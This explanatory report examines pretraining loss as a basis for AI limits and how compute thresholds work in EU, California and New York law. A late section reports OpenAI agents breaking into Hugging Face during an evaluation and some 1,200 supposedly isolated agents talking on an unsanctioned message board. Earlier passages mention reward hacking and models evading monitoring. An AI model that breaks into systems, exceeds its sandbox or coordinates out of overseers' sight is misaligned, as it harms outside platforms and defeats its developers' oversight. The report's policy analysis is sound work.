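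The choice of test text is another possible cause. Raschka cites the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous decisions that still improve pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, loss on its own code would have fallen faster than loss on other text.

Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break at the same point. In a note of 5 December, which had less review than METR's research reports, three METR researchers hypothesize that benchmark results depend both on loss and on how well a model uses many output tokens, for example to reason at length. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of output tokens in 2024 and 2025, while their loss stayed flat, and more of the gain in 2026 came from lower loss. A capability index could then have kept rising at a similar rate throughout.

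OpenAI reports that as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which fits this idea. A direct test would score the same models on benchmarks while making them answer immediately. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should accelerate in 2026 even though the ordinary scores don't.

### Why the two companies' numbers can't be compared

Anthropic published its own series on 4 December. The table, based on figures 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts, also gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of benchmark results.

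| Claude model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
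| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Within this series, the loss of an internal model is an early indicator of upcoming releases. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, three months before it released Fable 5.2 with nearly the same loss.

METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because OpenAI's loss had been so flat before. The internal models account for most of the apparent speed-up. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. Ending the series with the November internal model instead raises the rate since April to 0.043 a year.

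Fable 5.2's loss is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but that is no evidence that Fable predicts text better, because, as METR warns, the companies measured their models on different data. A difference in units could also produce a gap this large. At four bytes per token, for example, Astra's 0.761 nats per token would be 0.27 bits per byte.

Percentage changes don't make the losses comparable either. Since March 2023, loss has fallen by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2 and by 16% from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Percentages remove the unit if each company kept its own unit constant, but the lowest achievable loss may differ between the two companies' texts. GPT-4 was also a stronger starting point than Claude 1.

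### Converting to bits per byte

Even on the same text, loss per token depends on the tokenizer. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. A larger vocabulary usually contains longer tokens, so the model makes fewer predictions for the same text, and each one is harder. To compare models fairly, one can divide by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = loss in nats per token ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token).

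The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts nats to bits. A byte is the unit of storage in a text file, and an ordinary English letter takes one byte.

Suppose that developer A reports a loss of 0.90 with tokens that average 4.5 bytes, and developer B reports 0.75 with tokens that average 3.5 bytes:

A: 0.90 ÷ (0.693 × 4.5) ≈ 0.289 bits per byte
B: 0.75 ÷ (0.693 × 3.5) ≈ 0.309 bits per byte.

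A has the better model, even though B's loss per token is 17% lower. On a text of one million bytes, A's model makes about 222,000 predictions at an average of 0.90 nats each, for a total of 200,000 nats. B's model makes about 286,000 easier predictions, for a total of about 214,000 nats. A's model would therefore compress the text to about 36,000 bytes, and B's to about 39,000. The totals would be equal if B's tokens averaged 3.75 bytes rather than 3.5, so this comparison requires an accurate figure for token length on the test text itself.

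The conversion only works if both developers test on the same text. Code is more predictable than most prose, and one model can be better than another at code but worse at prose. Suppose the figures above are for code, and that on novels A gets 0.62 bits per byte and B gets 0.58. If the test is 80% code and 20% novels, A does better, with 0.355 bits per byte to B's 0.363. If it is half code and half novels, B does better, with 0.445 to A's 0.454.

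OpenAI's own code would be a particularly poor choice for a shared test, because OpenAI has probably trained its models on similar code by the same programmers. A fair test would need text that is new or secret, so that no developer has trained on it. Every model would also need to see the same amount of preceding text before each prediction, since more context makes the next token easier to predict.

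Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily. Running the test is harder because the leading companies sell their models after reinforcement learning. Outsiders would need the developers to run the test or give them access to the pretrained versions.

### Kaplan's objections

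Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its figures but argued against using loss as the main basis for limits. The first objection was that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. As evidence, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's scores for the same models.

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
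| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern between June 2024 and February 2025, when Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points with no change in loss.

These gaps are too large for test conditions to explain, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that reasoning raises capability without lowering loss. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in the 2026 figures, where Anthropic's internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower on AECI. If loss can misorder two models from the same company, it can also misorder finished models from different companies.

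Kaplan's second objection is that developers could distort loss with almost no harm to their business. Customers pay for good answers, and few would care if the pretrained model behind them predicted text slightly worse. A developer could change how quickly the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) declines at the end of pretraining. It could also add other training objectives or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. All of these can raise the measured loss without weakening the model produced by reinforcement learning. But a developer could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or misreporting its results.

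In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter because it would give the correct token a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this but might struggle with subtler cases. A developer might have good technical reasons to predict several tokens at once or use an unusual tokenizer, and either change could make its loss hard to interpret.

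Whether developers want their loss to look high or low depends on how people use the number. Under a limit, they want it to look high. If investors or customers ranked developers by loss, developers would want it to look low, and could train on text resembling the test to lower it.

The third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models. They could also move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Kaplan considers this path more dangerous because reinforcement learning tasks, of which Anthropic uses thousands, can have flawed rewards that teach a model to pursue high scores by unwanted means.

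As evidence that stronger pretraining can help with safety, Kaplan published misbehaviour scores from an automated audit of four models that went through later training at the same time. Lower scores are better.

| Claude model, from smallest to largest | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test. The comparison varies the strength of the pretrained model, so it doesn't directly address the main worry, which is about developers who compensate for a weaker pretrained model with more reinforcement learning. A better test would hold capability constant and compare a small model with heavy reinforcement learning to a large one with little.

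Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. But Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve too, and thinks it would be riskier to limit pretraining without also limiting reinforcement learning.

Larsen and colleagues on balance favour a loss limit because they think it would gain time and give the industry a standard to improve, but they have further doubts about it. Current pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit held, then apply them all at once if it ended.

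### Where the two scientists agree

Pachocki and Kaplan both want to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control, and both consider loss informative. They disagree mostly about how much to rely on it. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, alongside capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

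Measuring companies' pretrained models on the same text, in a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, would show whose model predicts that text better. It would also show how far apart the companies are in time. If one company reached 0.30 bits per byte in March and another in August, the second would be five months behind in pretraining on that measure. The comparison would also help explain the 2026 break, since an industry-wide advance should appear in every company's curve and a catch-up at OpenAI only in its own. Google has not published a comparable series.

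A shared test wouldn't show how much a gap in loss matters, because the floor (the lowest achievable loss) is unknown. OpenAI's drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.761 removed 24% of the avoidable loss if the floor on its code is 0.3, but 57% if the floor is 0.65. A shared test also wouldn't rank the products people use, since a company that is behind in pretraining can still lead after reinforcement learning.

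## Judging whether a model crosses a legal compute threshold

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article, observes that every AI policy has to separate the models that call for regulation from those that don't. The European Union, California and New York all do this by training compute, though they set different thresholds and count slightly different things toward them. The developers of most leading models keep their training compute secret.

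### What each law counts

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That would be hard to establish for every new release, so the article adds a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU AI Act's threshold applies to the cumulative compute used to train a model. According to recital 111, this includes computation for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. That description covers reinforcement learning but not tests that only measure the finished model.

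The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let providers estimate total training compute from their hardware use or by counting operations, the same two direct methods that outsiders use. The provider must judge the estimate accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore comply even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10²⁵. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ leaves some doubt about whether the model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

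California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The EU rule mentions only floating-point operations, so a literal reading might exclude integer operations. The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

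New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with tests based on the cost of compute and a clause on models distilled from frontier models. Later amendments largely replaced the cost tests with California's tests. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with New York's and California's.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
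|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Status in December 2026 | Applies to new models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Stages counted | All work meant to raise capability before deployment, including synthetic data | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | As in California |
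| Error allowed | 30%, under the guidelines | None stated | None stated |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the full duties | Also $500 million |
| Contesting coverage | The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk | No special procedure | No special procedure |

How synthetic data is counted could decide a close case. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, and has a larger model write some of the training text, using another 1.5 × 10²⁵. The total is 9 × 10²⁵ if generating the text is excluded and 1.05 × 10²⁶ if it is included. Both totals are far above the EU threshold, but the model's status in California depends on whether generating the text was part of "the original training run", a phrase the statute doesn't define. Neither law's wording mentions the computation used to train the larger model.

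### Who has to report and who can know

A developer can calculate a model's total training compute from its own records. A cloud company that rents out the chips may know how many chip-hours the developer used, but not necessarily which model they were used for. Everyone else depends on the developer's disclosures, legal powers to demand information, or estimates.

Under Article 52 of the EU act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan large pretraining runs in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total compute before the run begins. The Commission may therefore learn about a model months before the public does.

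When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Benchmark scores far below those of the leading models would be natural evidence, since the presumption is about capability. The Commission can reject these arguments. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its size, benchmark results and the number of businesses that use it. After six months the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

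The Commission can investigate without relying on notifications. Providers of general-purpose models must document the compute they used and provide the record on request, although the act exempts some open-weight models without systemic risk. Article 91 lets the Commission demand further information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

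The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders can learn from the list that a model is covered, but not how much compute it took or whether compute was the reason it was covered. Epoch AI's list of models above the compute threshold is no substitute, because its researchers compiled it from public evidence at about the time the notification duty began.

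Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it can use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

SB 53 requires no equivalent notification. Developers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and the public sees only the resulting disclosures. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An analysis for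 the California State Assembly calls this "a very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and could demand training records in an investigation. But the act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't request them to find out a model's compute. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the act, lists which companies to cover among the early design choices that will shape how California manages risks for years.

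Compliance documents are weak evidence that a particular model crosses the threshold. Under SB 53, a single frontier model, even one still in training, makes its developer a frontier developer. Anthropic published a framework for complying with the law in December 2025, but most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company may also publish a report for a model below the threshold as a precaution.

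*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its Astra models, including for loss of control, despite committing to do so. The accusation depends on California's SB 53 covering OpenAI, but it provides no evidence of how much compute Astra took.

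### The chance that a model is over the line

An outsider with an estimate and a margin of error can calculate the probability that a model exceeds a threshold. Compute estimates tend to be wrong by a factor, not by a fixed amount, so it makes sense to work with logarithms and assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the 90% interval extends by a factor k in each direction, the standard deviation is

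s = log₁₀(k) ÷ 1.645,

because 90% of a normal distribution is within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The probability is then

chance of exceeding the threshold = Φ(log₁₀(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations.

Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels the estimate "speculative", which corresponds to a factor of 31. The standard deviation s is therefore 1.491 ÷ 1.645, or 0.907, in log₁₀ units. The estimate is 1.5 times California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Since log₁₀(1.5) is 0.176, it is 0.19 standard deviations above that threshold, which gives the model about a 58% chance of exceeding it. The estimate is 1.30 standard deviations above the EU threshold, which gives about a 90% chance.

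With a factor of 3 instead of 31, the first figure rises to about 73%. The table also includes Claude Sonnet 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10²⁵, and shows all three of Epoch AI's intervals for each estimate.

| Estimate and threshold | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁶, chance of exceeding 10²⁶ | 73% | 61% | 58% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶, chance of exceeding 10²⁵ | over 99% | 97% | 90% |
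| 5 × 10²⁵, chance of exceeding 10²⁶ | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 5 × 10²⁵, chance of exceeding 10²⁵ | 99% | 87% | 78% |

A wider interval moves every probability towards 50%. When the estimate is below the threshold, knowing less about a model therefore makes it look more likely to be covered. An estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ with an uncertainty factor of 31 still leaves a 37% chance that the model exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold.

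The result also depends on which of Epoch AI's statements one uses. Epoch AI says in its notes that Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is exactly 10²⁶, so the chance of exceeding California's threshold is 50%, and the chance of exceeding the EU's is close to 100%.

The calculation assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, which isn't true of every method. For example, imputation from benchmark scores overestimates the compute of newer models. If an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ came from a method that typically doubles the true value, the corrected estimate would be 7.5 × 10²⁵. This correction would matter more if the estimate looked precise. The chance of exceeding 10²⁶ would fall from 73% to 33% with an uncertainty factor of 3, but only from 58% to 45% with a factor of 31.

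The probability required depends on the decision it is used to justify. A 58% chance is easily enough for a regulator to ask the developer for its records, since asking takes little effort and the answer could show whether the model crossed the threshold. It would be a poor basis for a fine or a newspaper report that the company had broken the law.

### Why agreement between estimates can mislead

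Several estimates are better than one only if they can be wrong in different ways. Suppose four analysts each produce an estimate with a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 either way. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average (on the logarithmic scale) is half that of a single estimate. The interval then extends a factor of about 5.6 either way, the square root of 31. If the average is 1.5 × 10²⁶, the chance that the true value exceeds 10²⁶ is 65%, compared with 58% for a single estimate of the same size.

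Two analysts may share assumptions even when they use quite different evidence. One might estimate a model's size from its price and the other from its answers to obscure questions, but both need the number of training tokens to get from size to compute. If both assume 30 trillion when the truth is 60 trillion, both compute estimates will be too low by the same factor of two, and averaging them won't remove the error. A similar problem arises when two analysts fit curves to the same public benchmark scores or start from the same Epoch AI figure.

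For n estimates with the same standard deviation s, and a correlation of r between the errors of any two,

standard deviation of the average = s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n).

With four estimates and a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the average is 0.92 × s, where s is the standard deviation of a single estimate. The interval shrinks only from a factor of 31 to a factor of about 24, and the chance of exceeding 10²⁶ stays at 58%. Even an unlimited number of such estimates would leave a factor of about 22. One estimate from hardware records that nobody else had used would add more information than a dozen new versions of the same price calculation.

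The correlation between the estimates is unknown, but listing the inputs to each one and checking which appear more than once gives a rough idea of it. If every estimate depends on the same guess about the number of tokens, the final interval should be at least as wide as the uncertainty in that guess.

### Capable models below the line and weaker ones above it

Even if every model's training compute were known exactly, a compute threshold would misclassify some models, because developers differ in how much capability they get from their compute. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts below 10²⁶ FLOP. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov names Opus 4.5 to 4.8 as the Claude models most likely to be below that threshold. If these estimates are right, GPT-5 and those versions of Opus are not frontier models under SB 53. The older and weaker Grok-3 is one, at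 an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is lower but leads to the same kind of error. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the six-times rule puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Yet it beats the original GPT-4, which used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The models that Epoch AI lists just above the threshold include Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain, each at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and neither was a leading model.

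Some models on Epoch AI's list are so close to the threshold that its exact wording matters. Epoch AI includes models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, while the EU presumption requires more than that. Inflection-2 is listed at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure its developer announced. The developer said only that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI still lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming it took at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2.

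As algorithmic efficiency improves, a fixed compute threshold will miss more models that would have been at the frontier when legislators chose it. At the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2023 would take about 5 × 10²³ in December 2026, a twentieth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. The trend may not hold for every capability.

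Under the EU act, the Commission can correct both errors by designating a capable model below the line or accepting a provider's case for exempting a weak one above it. SB 53 has no such procedure. Its revenue test lightens the duties of smaller companies, but revenue isn't closely tied to risk either. At the price per FLOP in the earlier $30 million example, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. Investors could give that much to a startup with almost no revenue, which would then have to produce a transparency report but no safety framework.

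backslashN worries about a related problem for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, called Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the theory that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be under supervision. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller unmonitored clusters could become dangerous much sooner.

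### Did the threshold exclude the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has since cited the incident as an example of what a compute threshold can miss. IT之家 reports that, according to McCandlish, the incident fell outside regulation because of sole reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. McCandlish attributed this claim to a California review, probably the one that *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced on 18 November.

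That announcement mentions dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited outside platforms, but it doesn't cite the compute threshold as a cause. It recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and more incident reporting. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold could refer to compute or to harm.

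The statute has both kinds of test. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and the incident has to involve a frontier model. It also has to be one of four kinds:

- someone gains access to the model's weights without authorization, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident;
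- the developer loses control of the model, causing death or bodily injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The published accounts of the break-in describe unauthorized access, not injuries or damage on this scale, so the first three kinds would not apply even if the agents ran on a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The fourth is arguable because METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. That might count as getting around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that the agents deceived OpenAI or that catastrophic risk materially increased.

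McCandlish's explanation is therefore right only if the incident met the fourth test and the model was below 10²⁶. OpenAI has not published the model's compute, so outsiders can't check whether it was below that threshold. The narrow definition of harm seems the more likely reason, so lowering the compute threshold alone might not have made the incident reportable.

The view of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also suggests that the compute threshold wasn't the obstacle. According to Pho, Wiener thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, along with a cost of more than $100 million, so if it would have covered the break-in, the compute threshold can't have been the obstacle. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its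 own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the incident.

### How many models will exceed the thresholds

Two studies from spring 2025 forecast how many models would exceed each compute threshold. Kumar and Manning expect the total compute used for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models according to how each model's compute compares with the largest model's. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra accounted for 90% of all training compute in their data, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a typical model in that group used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, there would have been about eight of them.

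Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects investment in the largest training run, hardware prices and training length to estimate that run's compute. It then uses the historical spread of models below the largest one to estimate how many will exceed a given threshold.

| Forecast | Date | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
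| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | – | about 30 (10–80) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | – | 235 (61–528) |

The ranges in the first row are 90% intervals. In the other rows, the ranges run from the median of a conservative scenario to the median of an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning put the April 2025 starting point at about 30 models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶.

Neither study counts legally covered models. Both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which is less complete for models well below the frontier. Epoch AI also counts each new training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, as one model. The EU guidelines take a similar approach to later work by the same provider, but a law that treated every version as a separate model would cover more models.

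Kumar and Manning list other reasons their forecast may differ from what the EU rules cover. Some Chinese models in the forecast may never be available in Europe, and some companies might avoid releasing covered models there. But companies that modify a covered model may also acquire duties. Kumar and Manning were also unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines have since included text-to-image and text-to-video models among those that may qualify.

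Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 matters most for the forecasts at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, that rate gives about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also put leading models well above California's threshold, at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic published an upper limit for most of its 2026 models that was a tenth of Sacks's figure.

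The disclosure weakens the assumption that a model near the frontier of capability also used near-frontier compute, but it doesn't refute the forecasts. Anthropic is one developer, and it would have supplied only a few of the 30 models anyway, because Epoch AI counts training runs instead of releases. If other developers make similar efficiency gains and use them to save money, instead of to get more out of ever larger runs, the count above 10²⁶ will grow more slowly than either study expects. The forecast for 10²⁵ is less affected, since Anthropic's stated limit is ten times that threshold.

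The forecasts will be hard to check for the same reason that a single model is hard to judge. Suppose 40 candidate models each have a 58% chance of exceeding 10²⁶, so the expected count is 23. If the errors were independent, the true count would very probably be between 18 and 28. If they were as strongly correlated as in the earlier example, a count as low as two or as high as 40 would be unsurprising, because one wrong assumption would shift nearly all the estimates across the threshold together.

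## Writing rules that do not rest on an undisclosed figure

Lawmakers can depend less on a number that only the developer knows by moving the compute threshold so that fewer leading models fall close to it, basing rules on something outsiders can observe, or giving someone outside the company a right to see its records.

### A lower compute line

Anthropic proposes keeping a compute threshold but lowering it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. According to McCandlish, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026.

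Anthropic's own record is the best argument for lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If developers can set capability records with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold at that level will miss some of the models that lawmakers most want to cover. A lower threshold would also make the leading models easier to classify. A model that outsiders estimate at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, give or take a factor of three, might exceed 10²⁶ but almost certainly exceeds 10²⁵. The doubtful cases would then be models such as Pangu Ultra and Metabrain, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With the same margin of error, each has about a 56% chance of exceeding the lower threshold, but misclassifying them would matter less because neither was a leading model.

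A lower threshold also covers many more models. Lowering it would have added 28 models in April 2025 and would add about 84 by the end of 2028, by Kumar and Manning's figures. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million at the price per FLOP used earlier, and many startups can afford that. Anthropic's restriction to large developers would exempt most of them, but the rule would then also have to define "large".

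Efficiency gains would soon offset the coverage gained by lowering the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress. At the slower rate of 3.5-fold a year that Mertens and colleagues found, it offsets about 22 months. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been below even the lower threshold.

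Epoch AI warns of the opposite problem, that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Which way the threshold should move depends on its purpose. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in June 2026 would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP by June 2028 to keep covering the same capability. To keep covering only the models nearest the frontier, it would have to rise with the largest training runs. At the 4.6-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's median scenario, it would reach about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the same date, more than 700 times the lower figure.

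A rule that follows the frontier automatically, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, would require regulators to know that run's compute, which may be the most closely guarded figure of all. A simpler approach is to let a regulator revise a fixed compute threshold and add or exempt individual models, as the European Commission can, and to keep the duties light enough that covering a weak model does little harm.

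McCandlish says a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently. Suppose Anthropic's flagship takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a rival's takes 3 × 10²⁶. California's current threshold covers only the rival's model and the lower one would cover both, so only Anthropic would gain new duties. This makes the proposal look less self-serving, although Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and risk reports and would have to change less than a company starting from nothing. McCandlish also wants rules to account for what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research, so Anthropic doesn't regard the lower threshold as sufficient.

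### Triggers based on capability

A capability trigger applies when a model reaches a given score on an index or passes a test for a dangerous ability. It addresses what lawmakers care about, and for a released model it doesn't require any undisclosed figure. It can also distinguish models that a loss limit can't, such as GPT-4o and o3.

A fixed index score would be awkward to write into law. Suppose a statute had set the line at 160 on Epoch AI's index. In the September data, four models scored above 160, but each one's 90% interval extended below it. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 161.1, had roughly a three-in-four chance of being over the line. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data or revises its method, and a developer whose model crossed the line because of such a change would have a good case in court.

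A statute could avoid some of this by naming a reference model instead of a score. For example, it might cover any model that is more likely than not to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. This comparison is more certain than either model's score because the two scores share much of their uncertainty. Over time, the rule would cover more ordinary models, as a fixed compute threshold does. That is a flaw if the aim is to supervise only the leading models, but not if the reference model's abilities are themselves dangerous.

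Dangerous-capability tests are more specific. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards. One such ability is helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, researchers can ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

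Such trials may be too small to show clearly whether a model exceeds the threshold. If four of 20 novices succeed without the model and nine of 20 succeed with it, the model appears to raise the success rate by 25 percentage points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 53 points. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 12 to 38 points. If a rule applied at an increase of 20 points, even the larger trial would be inconclusive.

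Capability triggers have a more basic weakness, which is timing. A developer can calculate a training run's compute before the run starts, but can't test the model until it is at least partly trained. A capability trigger is therefore early enough for duties that begin at release, but too late for a duty to protect the model's parameters from theft during training or to limit the company's internal use of the model. Regulators could require tests on partly trained versions, and developers could use pretraining loss as an early warning, which Kaplan says can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

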